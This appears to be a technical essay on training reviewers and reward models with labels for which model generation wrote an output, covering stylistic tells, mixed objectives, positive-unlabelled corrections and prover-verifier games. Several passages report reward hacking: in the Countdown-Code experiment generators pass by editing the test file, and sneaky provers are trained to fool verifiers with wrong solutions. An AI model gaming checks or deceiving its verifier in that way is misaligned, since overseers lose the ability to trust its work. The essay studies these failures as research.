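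In a bug-fixing experiment in *Right in the Right Way*, one version of the generator learned style without correctness. It was rewarded only when its repairs looked like those of human programmers. It learned to make small edits, as the programmers had, but its repairs were no more likely to pass the tests. The size of an edit is directly visible in the examples, whereas correctness has to be inferred.

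If the reviewer recognises the source perfectly, the generator may learn even less. Żołna and colleagues tried giving a reward of 1 to every image from a human demonstration and 0 to every image from the robot, so none of the robot's attempts scored better than another. On the simple lifting task, the robot still reached about half the reward it got with their improved discriminator, probably because its training data also included the human demonstrations. When the extra blocks were present, it failed to learn the task.

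### Removing the tells

The most direct remedy is to hide the features that reveal which model wrote an answer. Sun and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on four open models from different companies. They trained a new classifier on each set of altered answers, so the results show how much a reviewer could still learn about which model wrote them.

| Treatment | Accuracy at naming the model (%) |
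|---|---|
| None | 96.3 |
| Ask for one paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0 |
| Ask for plain text without formatting | 91.4 |
| Have another model paraphrase the answer | 92.2 |
| Have another model translate it into Chinese | 92.7 |
| Have another model summarise it in one paragraph | 57.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 |

A developer can match length by asking both models for answers of similar length, or by selecting saved pairs whose lengths already match. This would have removed the main cue in the story experiment, but the table shows how much other evidence of which model wrote an answer can remain. Matching length also doesn't remove differences in vocabulary.

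Another model can rewrite all the outputs in one style. It must rewrite both the old and the new outputs, because if it rewrote only the old ones, the reviewer could identify them almost perfectly by the rewriting model's style. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, paraphrasing alone removed little of the signal that identifies the source model. Modarres and colleagues combined full paraphrasing with the removal of formatting, punctuation, capital letters, and opening and closing words. Accuracy at identifying which of eight model families produced a text fell from 81.4% to 55.9%, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The rewriting model may also correct mistakes or introduce new ones, which would change the quality that the reviewer is supposed to judge.

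**Comparing summaries or extracted answers.** Summaries removed more of the signal than any other treatment in the table, and they worked well in the story experiment. But a summary of a proof may leave out the one line that contains the error. For questions with a short final answer, the developer can show the reviewer only the question and that answer, which removes almost all style. Showing only the answer means the reviewer has to judge it without seeing the reasoning, and it does not work for essays. Either way, the reviewer must see outputs in the same form during training and in use.

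A similar approach has worked with video. In *SeMAIL* (2023), an agent and an expert performed the same task in front of different backgrounds. A discriminator using all the visual information recognised the agent almost every time and gave it almost no useful reward. With only the task-relevant information, the discriminator's score was close to 0.5 and could guide the agent.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and accuracy at telling their answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. To give both generations the same style, a developer could fine-tune copies of each on a common set of answers before collecting outputs. This requires access to both models' weights, so it can't help with outputs saved from a model that is no longer available. The fine-tuning might also change how often each generation is correct, and nobody appears to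 have tested this method with age labels.

TRAIL, a method by Żołna and colleagues, penalises the discriminator for using irrelevant cues without needing a list of them. It uses two extra sets of images, one from the human demonstrations and one from the robot's attempts. Both contain only the first 10 images of each episode, before the robot had done much of the task, so they differ only in irrelevant ways. Whenever the discriminator separated these sets with at least 50% accuracy, training reversed its usual loss on them, which made it unlearn the cues it was using. With the two extra blocks present, TRAIL raised the robot's best reward from about 30 to about 180. TRAIL also relied on random distortions of the images, and without them the reward was only about 10.

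For a text reviewer, the opening words of each answer could replace the early images, since they often show style before any of the solution appears. Using them requires no correctness labels, but they cover only part of the answer. After paraphrasing the text and removing surface features, Modarres and colleagues could identify the model better from the last 50 words than from the first 50 (27% against 22%). Correct answers from both generations would make a more complete set, but the developer would need ground truth to identify them.

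Stronger general regularisation, which favours simpler reviewers, is not a reliable substitute for these methods. Żołna and colleagues warn that it can make the problem worse when the irrelevant cue is the simpler one. But *DynaCF* (2026) points out that many targeted remedies depend on someone identifying the shortcuts in advance, so they can miss others.

Even a modest remaining stylistic cue can matter. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked its own test data with classifiers that saw only stylistic features, and none exceeded 65% accuracy at separating preferred answers from rejected ones. That is reassuring for a benchmark whose labels concern answer quality. Under the age label in the running example, however, a single cue with 65% accuracy would be strong enough to make the reviewer rank some wrong answers above correct ones.

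### When style is part of quality

One objection to these remedies is that style can be part of what makes an answer good. In bug fixing, programmers usually want a small change that is easy to review. *Right in the Right Way* found that a generator rewarded only for passing tests often rewrote the whole program. The discriminator helped because it detected this difference in style, so hiding the size of the edit would have removed a useful signal. Style is even harder to separate from quality in advice and essays, because clarity and tone affect whether the answer helps the reader.

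This is a good reason to keep some stylistic features, but it doesn't justify treating every new habit as an improvement. In the bug-fixing experiment, the researchers had a reason to prefer the human programmers' style. A model's age gives no comparable reason to prefer the newer model's style. An age label would reward a newer model for explaining things more clearly, but also for flattering users more, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did.

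A developer therefore has to decide which features matter for the task. A reviewer of bug fixes might need to see the size of an edit but not the chatty sentence that introduces it. When it is unclear whether a feature matters, readers can compare two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature.

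## How should correctness and age be weighted, and what happens to correct old answers?

A developer who can grade some outputs can also defend against tells with the mixed objective, which combines a correctness loss and an age loss. When both losses cover the same outputs, the correctness loss raises the score of a correct old answer and the age loss lowers it. The mixing weight λ is the age loss's share of the objective, and it sets the balance between the two.

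### The best score under the mixed objective

Take a group of outputs that the reviewer cannot tell apart. Let c be the share that is correct and n the share that the newer generation wrote. If the reviewer gives the whole group the score s, the average loss is

−(1 − λ) × [c × log s + (1 − c) × log(1 − s)] − λ × [n × log s + (1 − n) × log(1 − s)]

Here log s has a total weight of (1 − λ)c + λn, and log(1 − s) has the rest. This is ordinary cross-entropy with one blended label, so the loss is lowest when the score equals the blend:

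best score = (1 − λ) × chance correct + λ × chance new

Suppose that tells reveal the age of every output and that the reviewer can always judge correctness. Both chances are then 0 or 1, and the formula gives these scores:

| Output | Best score | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, new | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, old | 1 − λ | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Wrong, new | λ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, old | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

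With λ = 0.3, the correct old answer outranks the wrong new one. With λ = 0.6, the order is reversed.

Now suppose that correctness is the only clue to an answer's age. In the running example, a correct answer has a 57% chance of being new and a wrong one 33%, so correct answers score higher than wrong ones at every λ. With λ = 0.6, every correct answer scores 0.74 and every wrong one 0.20. Even at λ = 1, where the correctness labels no longer count, the scores are 0.57 and 0.33.

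Most pairs of generations lie somewhere between these extremes. In general, a correct answer outranks a wrong one that looks newer if

λ < (gap in chance correct) / (gap in chance correct + gap in chance new)

If a tell appears in 95% of old outputs and 5% of new ones, a correct answer with the tell has a 7% chance of being new, and a wrong answer without it has a 90% chance. A reviewer that judges correctness perfectly will still rank the correct answer higher as long as λ, the weight on age, is no more than 0.54. For a weaker tell that appears in 63% of old outputs and 37% of new ones, the limit is 0.98.

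Even with λ below 0.5, a reviewer can prefer the answer that is less likely to be correct, because real reviewers are often unsure about correctness. Suppose that age is fully visible. An old answer shows signs of quality that are four times as common in correct answers as in wrong ones, and a new answer shows signs of error that are four times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. In the running example, the old answer then has an 86% chance of being correct and the new one 50%. With λ = 0.3, they score 0.60 and 0.65, so the reviewer prefers the new answer. Here λ would have to be below 0.26 to prevent this, and weaker evidence would lower the limit further. A developer therefore cannot choose a safe λ without knowing how strong the tells are and how well the reviewer judges correctness.

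### Strict cut-offs lower the limit

A reviewer that accepts or rejects outputs also needs a cut-off. If age is fully visible, a correct old answer scores 1 − λ, so the reviewer accepts it only if the cut-off is no higher than that. A wrong new answer scores λ, so the reviewer rejects it only if the cut-off is above λ.

| λ | Cut-offs that treat both answers correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.1, up to 0.9 |
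| 0.3 | above 0.3, up to 0.7 |
| 0.45 | above 0.45, up to 0.55 |
| 0.6 | none |

A developer who wants to let few errors through might choose a cut-off of 0.9, but λ could then be at most 0.1 for correct old answers to pass. With λ = 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.8, the reviewer ranks the two answers correctly but still rejects every correct old answer.

Strict cut-offs can cause problems even when the outputs contain no tells, because the age term lowers the score of every correct answer. In the running example, a correct answer then scores 1 − 0.43λ, so a cut-off of 0.8 rejects every output once λ exceeds 0.47. Lowering the cut-off fixes this because correct answers still score higher than wrong ones. When some wrong answers score higher than correct ones, no cut-off can separate the two.

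How the reviewer treats old answers matters even if it will only judge new ones, because some new outputs also look old. In the example with the strong tell, 5% of the newer generation's outputs contain the tell, and the reviewer marks those down even when they are correct. Old answers also matter directly if a developer samples from several checkpoints, as in the AIME experiment, where older checkpoints found solutions that the final one rarely or never produced.

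### When the two losses cover different outputs

The formula changes if the correctness loss uses a small graded set and the age loss a large ungraded one. Let a be how common a kind of text is in the graded set and b how common it is in the ungraded set. The best score for that kind of text is then

[(1 − λ) × a × chance correct + λ × b × chance new] / [(1 − λ) × a + λ × b]

If a text is four times as common in the ungraded set as in the graded set, age accounts for half of its score even at λ = 0.2. If the graded set contains only mathematics problems and the ungraded set also contains essays, a is zero for every essay, so an essay's best score is its chance of being new, however small λ is.

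A real reviewer might apply some of what it learned about mathematics to essays, since one network scores both, but the objective does not reward this. A small λ therefore offers the least protection on open-ended tasks, where developers have the most reason to use age labels.

### Experiments with similar objectives

A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study that trains a reviewer on both correctness and age and varies their relative weights. The formula shows what an ideal reviewer would do, but there seem to be no measurements to compare it with.

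The closest evidence on how to weight age comes from Li and colleagues' EvoLM ablations, which varied the share of age-labelled pairs in training. The generator's scores showed no clear trend as that share changed, and none of the runs included a correctness term.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines correctness with a different label of origin. Its generator solves mathematics problems, and its reviewer divides each solution into short passages and judges whether each one is sound. The reviewer earns one reward for distinguishing passages of reference solutions from the generator's own, and another for agreeing with the correctness of the generator's final answer. These rewards conflict in the same way as the two terms of the mixed objective. If the generator writes a sound passage on the way to a correct answer, the correctness reward favours judging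 it sound, while the origin reward favours judging it unsound.

The origin reward had a weight of 1 and the correctness reward a weight of 0.5. These weights aren't equivalent to λ = 0.67, because one reward is a log-probability and the other a rate of agreement. In their ablation, Liu and colleagues turned each reward on or off without trying intermediate weights. The table gives the generator's accuracy on two years of AIME problems.

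| Rewards that train the reviewer | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (reviewer frozen) | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Correctness | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Origin | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Using both rewards worked best, so origin labels can add something to correctness labels despite the conflict between them. But the differences were only about one percentage point, and the experiment's design favoured the origin label. The reviewer had already trained on another model's judgements of which passages were sound, and the accepted passages were reference reasoning, which is a better standard than the newest model's output.

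The same paper shows that an origin reward can teach style. Liu and colleagues trained the reviewer to distinguish Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, then used it to train the generator. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training, but only 55.9% of the time afterwards, which is close to chance.

### Treating old outputs as a mixture

A developer can change the assumption behind the age term instead of choosing a smaller λ. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on examples known to be positive and a second set that mixes positives and negatives. Here, the positives are answers known to be correct, and the mixed set is the old outputs.

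In the running example, 60% of old outputs are correct. If correct old answers look like the known correct ones, the reviewer's loss on the wrong old answers can be found by subtraction:

loss from wrong old answers = reject loss on old outputs − 0.6 × reject loss on known correct answers

The "reject loss" is the reviewer's loss on an output if it should have rejected that output. The earlier reviewer accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and therefore 58% of old outputs. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, its average reject loss is 0.90 on known correct answers and 0.58 on old outputs. Correct answers make up 60% of old outputs, so they contribute 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 of that 0.58. Subtracting this contribution leaves 0.04, which is the true loss from accepting a tenth of the 40% of old outputs that are wrong.

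Adding 0.6 times the accept loss on the known correct answers gives the full objective. Lu and colleagues derived a correction for two unlabelled sets, and this objective is the special case where every output in one set is correct and the reviewer will judge outputs like the old ones.

The newer generation's ungraded outputs can't serve as known correct answers because 20% of them are wrong. Without tells, a reviewer trained as if they were all correct would score correct answers 0.80 and wrong ones 0.30. It would still rank correct answers above wrong ones, but its scores would no longer accurately estimate the chance of correctness.

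In *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to adversarial training of image generators. An ordinary discriminator learns to reject every generated image, even as the generator improves. Theirs treats generated images as a mixture of good and bad ones. They tested it with four common adversarial losses on five image collections, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images as a group are more like real ones.

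The correction lowered this distance in 19 of the 20 comparisons. With the standard loss, the distance fell from 43.39 to 31.02 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 46.13 to 16.90 on pictures of cats. Guo and colleagues used a single random seed, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. They measured the quality of the generated images, which is only indirect evidence that the discriminator judged individual images better.

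*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied the same correction to simulated robots. A discriminator compared expert demonstrations with the robot's own stored attempts, and its score was the robot's reward. Treating all those attempts as failures becomes less accurate as the robot learns the task.

The correction made little difference on an easy walking task. When the robot had to lift an object, it learned faster with the correction and came close to the expert's performance. It also stacked blocks much better, although it did not fully master this.

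Xu and Denil also tested the discriminators themselves on held-out demonstrations of the lifting task. The ordinary discriminator classified fewer of these as successes as training went on, which shows that it had learned to recognise the particular demonstrations in its training set. The corrected one continued to classify all of them as successes. Both discriminators classified nearly all of a set of failed attempts as failures.

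**Stored attempts as rejects.** The closest test of labelling old outputs as worse is *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), in which Żołna, Novikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm from a few demonstrations and thousands of stored episodes of mixed quality. About a quarter of the episodes were successful, and most of the successes were in the unlabelled set. The table compares the robot's average score on two tasks under different treatments of that set.

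| Treatment of the stored episodes | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 for every stored episode | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, all stored episodes as rejects | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, positive-unlabelled correction | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

Giving every stored episode a reward of 0 worked worst. Training a reward model on the same labels did better, probably because it could assign some reward to stored episodes that resembled the demonstrations. The correction improved results on both tasks, but they were still worse than with the true rewards. TRAIL, a tell-removal method used in place of the correction, scored 224 on Slide but only 178 on Stack Banana, so neither method was better on both tasks.

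### Setting the share of correct old answers

The correction depends on the share of old outputs that are correct. If a developer assumes a share lower than the true 60%, the best score for a correct answer without tells is the assumed share divided by 0.6. An assumed share of 30% gives correct answers a score of 0.5, and a share near zero gives them a score near zero.

Xu and Denil found this pattern on the lifting task. The discriminator classified every attempt as a failure when they set the share too low, and as a success when they set it too high. They found by trial and error that 0.5 worked best.

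The right share also rises as the generator improves, so Guo and colleagues raised it gradually from 0.1 to 0.7 in most experiments. On the cat pictures, they also tried fixing it at 0.5, which gave the worst images early on and the best at the end, with large fluctuations along the way.

A developer using age labels has an advantage over both groups, because they can measure the older generation's accuracy with a benchmark. But one overall figure will be wrong for many individual tasks, so a separate figure for each type of question would be more accurate.

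### Why tells weaken this correction

The subtraction works only if correct old answers look like the known correct ones. Guo and colleagues assume this when they use real images in place of good generated ones.

Suppose that all the known correct answers come from the newer generation and that the tell appears in 95% of old outputs and 5% of new ones. Of 100 old outputs, 60 are correct, so the correction subtracts the reject loss of 60 known correct answers. But these do not match the 60 that it should remove:

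| Correct answers | Among 100 old outputs | Removed by the correction | Remaining as rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tell | 57 | 3 | 54 |
| Without the tell | 3 | 57 | −54 |

Nearly all correct answers in the old style still count as rejects, and their best score is about 0.05. The negative number means the correction removed more rejects than there were.

A negative total is also a problem in ordinary training. A reviewer that memorises its examples can accept every known correct answer and reject every old output. If each mistake counts as 1, the subtraction gives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, although a real loss cannot be negative. Both Guo and colleagues and Xu and Denil therefore set a floor at or just below zero, past which lowering the difference further no longer counts as an improvement.

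This floor may also limit the damage from tells. Xu and Denil changed the shapes of some irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the robot's environment, so the discriminator could easily tell the two apart. The corrected methods still did better than the uncorrected ones. One version stayed close to the best possible performance, but it used the discriminator only to decide when to rely on a separate reward model trained on true rewards.

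These results show that a tell does not always make the correction useless. But a floor doesn't identify the correct old outputs. Xu and Denil note that the method pushes the reviewer to accept some of the unlabelled examples, but which ones depends on the model's own tendencies. A developer can address the mismatch more directly by grading a sample of old outputs and using the correct ones as known correct answers. These contain the older generation's tells, so the subtraction removes the right kind of text.

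### Rejecting only the old outputs known to be wrong

If all the old outputs can be graded, the developer can drop the correct ones and reject only the errors. Suppose each generation answers 100 questions, the old model gets 60 right and the new one gets 80 right, and all the new outputs remain accepts. The training set then contains 80 correct answers, all accepted, and 60 wrong ones, of which 20 are accepts and 40 are rejects. If nothing else in an answer reveals which model wrote it, the best score is 1 for a correct answer and 0.33 for a wrong one, compared with 0.57 and 0.33 before filtering.

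But dropping the correct old answers can make the tell more misleading. With the strong tell, the filtered training set contains 38 old errors with the tell and 5 new outputs with it. Only 12% of outputs with the tell are therefore accepts, compared with 98% of outputs without it. A reviewer that struggles to judge correctness will probably use the tell instead and reject correct answers in the old style.

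Keeping the correct old answers and labeling them as accepts is safer. If the new outputs are graded as well, 61% of outputs with the tell are accepts, compared with 79% of those without it. The remaining difference exists because the older generation makes more mistakes.

These labels train the reviewer on correctness alone. Old outputs are still useful because they contain more errors to learn from, twice as many as the new outputs in the running example. The extra errors help most when newer models rarely make errors, although the older models' mistakes may be of a kind that the newer ones no longer make.

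Once an output has been graded, the age label adds no information about its correctness. The reviewer can only learn from the label how correct new answers differ from correct old ones in other ways, whether or not those differences are improvements.

### Multiplying correctness by a second score

A developer who wants to reward other qualities can keep them separate from correctness. *Right in the Right Way* does this with a method called VARL. The generator's reward for each output is

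reward = (1 if the output passes the correctness check, otherwise 0) × discriminator's score

The score is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the output. Wrong outputs always get 0, so the only model outputs needed to train the discriminator are those that passed the check.

The score has to stay between 0 and 1. VARL's average reward on a question is the generator's pass rate multiplied by the average score of its passing outputs. If the score could be negative, as the logarithm of the discriminator's odds can be, the generator might get a higher average reward by passing less often.

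VARL also gives correct old outputs a negative label. In each discriminator training batch, half of the model outputs come from the most recent passing outputs and half from a random sample of all passing outputs so far. The older outputs help the discriminator keep recognizing habits that the generator might return to. The negative label means only that a model wrote the output, so it doesn't mark correct outputs as incorrect.

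In the bug-fixing experiment, the generator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 22,000 faulty Python programs with human-written repairs. VARL raised the share of programs the generator repaired from 50% to 65%. Training on the correctness check alone reached similar accuracy, but only VARL combined that accuracy with changes about as small as the human programmers'.

The Countdown-Code task shows how a model can exploit a flawed correctness check. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the file that tests the solution, so it can pass by altering the test. About 10% of the example solutions, which came from another model, did this.

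VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while cheating made up about 1% of outputs. Training on the flawed check alone led the generator to alter the test instead of solving the problem. Cheating stayed above 96% even when the generator was penalised for moving away from its starting point, at every strength of the penalty. Under VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model.

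This protection depends on which source the discriminator favours. If it had distinguished new outputs from old ones, it would have scored cheating higher as cheating spread and became typical of the new outputs.

### Adding the rewards instead

*Right in the Right Way* also tested a version that adds the two rewards. The illustrative scores below show how adding them changes the generator's incentives.

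| Output | Passes the check | Discriminator's score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and natural | yes | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Passes by cheating | yes | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong but natural | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With the sum, cheating earns 70% as much as a correct answer and twice as much as an honest failure. With the product, it earns only 10% as much as a correct answer.

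The choice made little difference in bug fixing. Smaller edits look more human, so both versions encouraged the generator to leave most of the program unchanged. The choice mattered much more on Countdown-Code, because cheating was easy to learn and still earned the full reward for passing the check. The product reduced the reward almost to zero once the discriminator detected the cheating.

### The weight in the reward is not λ

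The mixing weight λ in the reviewer's loss determines what the reviewer's score means. It is easy to confuse with a weight in the generator's reward, which determines how much that score counts. Liu and colleagues set both kinds of weight. In the generator's reward, they weighted the final answer's correctness and the reviewer's score equally.

Suppose the generator earns 1 for passing a reliable correctness check, plus w times the reviewer's score. If age is fully visible, a correct answer in the old style earns 1 + w(1 − λ), and a wrong answer in the new style earns wλ. A reviewer with λ = 0.6 scores the wrong answer higher, but the correct one still earns more in total as long as w is below 5. If the reviewer is trained on age alone (λ = 1), w must be below 1 for the correct answer to earn more.

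On tasks that the developer cannot grade, the reward is just the reviewer's score multiplied by its weight, w. If the reviewer scores a wrong answer above a correct one, lowering w reduces both rewards in proportion, so the wrong answer still gets the higher reward. A small weight therefore will not correct a reviewer that ranks answers badly.

Multiplying by a reliable correctness check ensures that wrong answers never get a higher reward than correct ones, even if the second score comes from age labels. But it doesn't stop that score from penalizing correct answers written in the old style. With the strong tell and a discriminator trained only on correct outputs, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.05 if it contains the tell and 0.95 if it doesn't, so training still strongly pushes the generator to drop the phrase.

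## Can training end in a reviewer that rejects everything?

If each new generation of models drops the habits of the last, old and new outputs may come to look alike. Training the reviewer to score old outputs lower then lowers its scores for new ones too. In the worst case, training reaches an equilibrium in which the reviewer rejects every output.

### A penalty on old outputs alone

The age term in the mixed objective is two-sided, because it raises the scores of new outputs as well as lowering those of old ones. A developer with a large archive might leave out the first half and simply penalise the reviewer for accepting anything old:

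total loss = correctness loss + μ × average of −log(1 − s) over old outputs

The weight μ can be any positive number. Suppose that a kind of output is equally common in the graded set and in the archive. If c is its chance of being correct, log s has a total weight of c in the loss, and log(1 − s) has a weight of (1 − c) + μ. The loss is therefore lowest at

best score = chance correct / (1 + μ)

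| μ | Surely correct answer | Answer with an 80% chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Once μ exceeds 1, even an answer that is certain to be correct scores below 0.5, so a reviewer with a cut-off of 0.5 rejects everything. More training would not help, because these scores already minimise the loss.

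The penalty divides every score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change and the reviewer could still pick the best of 100 answers. A developer who knows μ could also fix the accept decision by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.5 / (1 + μ), which is 0.125 at μ = 3.

This repair works only if old and new outputs look alike. Suppose that the graded outputs come from the newer generation in the running example, and that a stylistic tell appears in 95% of old outputs and 5% of new ones. At μ = 3, a correct answer scores 0.89 without the tell and 0.02 with it, so the reviewer rejects the old style and accepts most correct answers in the new one. But if the generator drops the tell completely and the archive fills up with its outputs, the score of a correct answer without the tell falls from 0.89 to 0.25. The answer is as good as before, but its style now matches the outputs filling the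 archive.

### Nine old generations for one new one

A two-sided term can have the same effect if old outputs greatly outnumber new ones. Suppose the archive holds nine old generations, each with as many outputs as the newest generation. Then 90% of the age labels are "reject", so a reviewer that always rejects matches 90% of them.

Whether a reviewer gains overall by always rejecting depends on λ, the weight on age. Suppose that 80% of the graded outputs, 80% of the newest generation's outputs and 60% of each old generation's outputs are correct. The table compares a reviewer that always rejects with a perfect judge of correctness.

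| Reviewer | Right on correctness labels | Right on age labels, nine old generations to one new | Right on age labels, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Judges correctness perfectly | 100% | 44% | 60% |

The 44% consists of the wrong old outputs (0.9 × 0.4) and the correct new ones (0.1 × 0.8). Always rejecting has the higher weighted accuracy when

0.2 × (1 − λ) + 0.9 × λ > 1 × (1 − λ) + 0.44 × λ

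which is true once λ passes about 0.63. With equal numbers of old and new outputs, the perfect judge wins at every λ, including λ = 1.

Reviewers are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy rather than the number of mistakes, but the change happens at the same value of λ. If the reviewer can detect only correctness, the optimal score for a correct answer drops below 0.5 when λ passes 0.63. At λ = 1, a correct answer scores 0.13 and a wrong one 0.05, compared with 0.57 and 0.33 for equal numbers. The correct answer still scores higher, so a cut-off of 0.1 would separate the two.

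A simpler solution is to draw equal numbers of old and new outputs for each training batch. VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, has a similar imbalance because its generator writes eight outputs per prompt and the data contain only one human reference. If all eight outputs passed the correctness check and the discriminator trained on all of them, it could be right 89% of the time by always answering "model". VARL picks one model output at random from each group to keep the discriminator's batches balanced.

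A pairwise loss keeps this balance however large the archive is, because every pair contains one accept and one reject. Lowering both scores equally does not reduce the loss.

### When the accepted generation becomes the rejected one

Equal numbers of accepts and rejects do not help if the generations stop differing. The newest generation's outputs are labeled as accepts in one round and as rejects in the next.

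Suppose that the newer generation writes a particular text with probability a and the older one with probability b. In balanced batches, the text contributes −a × log s − b × log(1 − s) to the loss. The derivative is zero when a / s = b / (1 − s), so

best score = a / (a + b)

This is the standard result for generative adversarial networks, with the newer generation in place of the real data. If both generations write alike, a equals b for every text and the best score is always 0.5. The average loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, and no reviewer can get a lower one on fresh outputs.

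A score of 0.5 means no preference, but with any higher cut-off, an output with that score is rejected. The other two problems also get worse. With nine identical old generations for each new one, the age term alone gives every output a score of 0.1. With a one-sided penalty at μ = 3, no output scores above 0.25.

In ordinary adversarial training, a score of 0.5 means that the generator has matched its target. *Right in the Right Way* proves that, with an ideal discriminator, the average score of the generator's outputs is at most 0.5 and reaches 0.5 only when their features have the same distribution as those of human text. Under age labels, the current generator is the accepted source, so its average score is the sum of a × a / (a + b) over all texts. This average is at least 0.5 and equals 0.5 only if the generator writes exactly like its predecessor. In the running example, where the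 two models differ only in correctness, the average is 0.524.

The generator and the reviewer therefore both do better when the generations are easy to tell apart, whereas in an adversarial network they would be opponents. The generator can make the generations easier to tell apart by making fewer mistakes, but also by adopting a new habit.

### What equal scores do to the generator

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train a generator on rewards. The generator writes several answers to the same question, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

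If the reward is the reviewer's accept-or-reject decision and the reviewer rejects the whole group, every reward equals the group average of 0, so the gradient is zero. If this happens on every question, the reward no longer changes the generator, and the next generation writes like this one. A reviewer trained on a large archive of identical outputs will again minimise its loss by rejecting everything. Training then leaves both models as they are, so this state is an equilibrium.

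Using the raw score as the reward can avoid this. With the one-sided penalty at μ = 3, certainly correct answers score 0.25 and certainly wrong ones score 0, so GRPO still favours the correct ones. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes scores of 0.25 and 0 train the generator as strongly as 1 and 0 would.

That division is harmful when the remaining differences are noise. Scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, exactly as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would. A reviewer that has learned nothing useful can therefore still cause large updates. (VARL leaves the division out.)

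Such updates can reinforce themselves. Suppose that half of the old outputs end with a question to the user, and that by chance 55% of the new ones do. If the generations are otherwise alike, a reviewer retrained on balanced age labels will score outputs with the question 0.524 and those without it 0.474. GRPO then makes the question more common, which may make it an even clearer sign of a new output when the next reviewer is trained. Once all outputs in the comparison end with the question, it no longer distinguishes new from old, and the generator has to differ from its predecessors in some other way.

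### Dead ends in prover-verifier games

Researchers have analysed similar failures in prover-verifier games, where a prover argues for an answer and a weaker verifier decides whether to believe it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the verifier is rewarded for giving the true answer to a yes-or-no question, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier says yes, whatever the truth. The aim is a verifier that some prover can always convince when the answer is yes, and that no prover can convince when the answer is no.

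Anil and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If both choose at the same time, the verifier may ignore the prover. The prover then has no reason to send useful messages, so the verifier has no reason to start reading them. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem because neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, which is also true of the reject-everything equilibrium.

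If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that contain no information, a failure the paper calls "flood-the-zone". In the paper's example, half the true answers are yes. An honest prover lets the verifier reject every false claim with certainty, which gives the prover an infinite loss. A prover that sends the same message every time gives the verifier nothing to judge by and limits its own loss to that of a coin flip. The verifier then outputs yes half the time only because half the answers are yes. If 90% of the answers were no, it would output no 90% of the time for the same reason, as in the calculation with nine old generations.

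These failures can occur even when every label is correct, so replacing age labels with correct ones would not guarantee a useful reviewer if the generator could make its outputs uninformative.

In theory, the remedy is for the verifier to commit to a rule before it sees the question, taking into account how the prover will respond. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this version gives a verifier with both desired properties. In practice, they alternated between training the two networks. Updating the verifier several times for each prover update helped stop it from ignoring the prover's messages early in training. Training the prover on the task beforehand also helped, because its first messages were then more likely to contain something useful.

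They also warn that a verifier can be accurate because it recognises the prover's "tell", a feature of the messages that happens to go with the right answer. To check for this, they froze the verifier and continued to optimise the prover, or the messages themselves, against it. When the task was to find a coloured pattern in an image, at least 99% of the frozen verifier's yes answers were still right, compared with 0% for a verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the truth.

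### Keeping old outputs without rejecting them

Anil and colleagues train the verifier on messages from the current prover, so they do not have to decide how to label old ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, keep solutions from earlier rounds. They trained a large language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller verifier could check. The large model earned rewards for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

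Each round began by training the verifier again from the same initial weights. Its training data mixed solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. Solutions were labeled by their final answers, so a correct solution by an old prover was still labeled correct in every later round. A verifier that rejected everything would have been right only half the time.

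The old solutions were useful without age labels. Over successive rounds, provers generally needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. When the verifier had about 1% of the prover's computing budget, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps.

In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues used no helpful or sneaky roles and rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score. They trained the prover in each round until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, which generally took longer in later rounds. They then added correct and incorrect solutions from all of that round's checkpoints to the verifier's training data. An age label would have marked the last checkpoint's mostly wrong solutions as accepts and better solutions from earlier checkpoints as rejects. The next verifier would have learned to prefer the solutions that had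 fooled the previous one.

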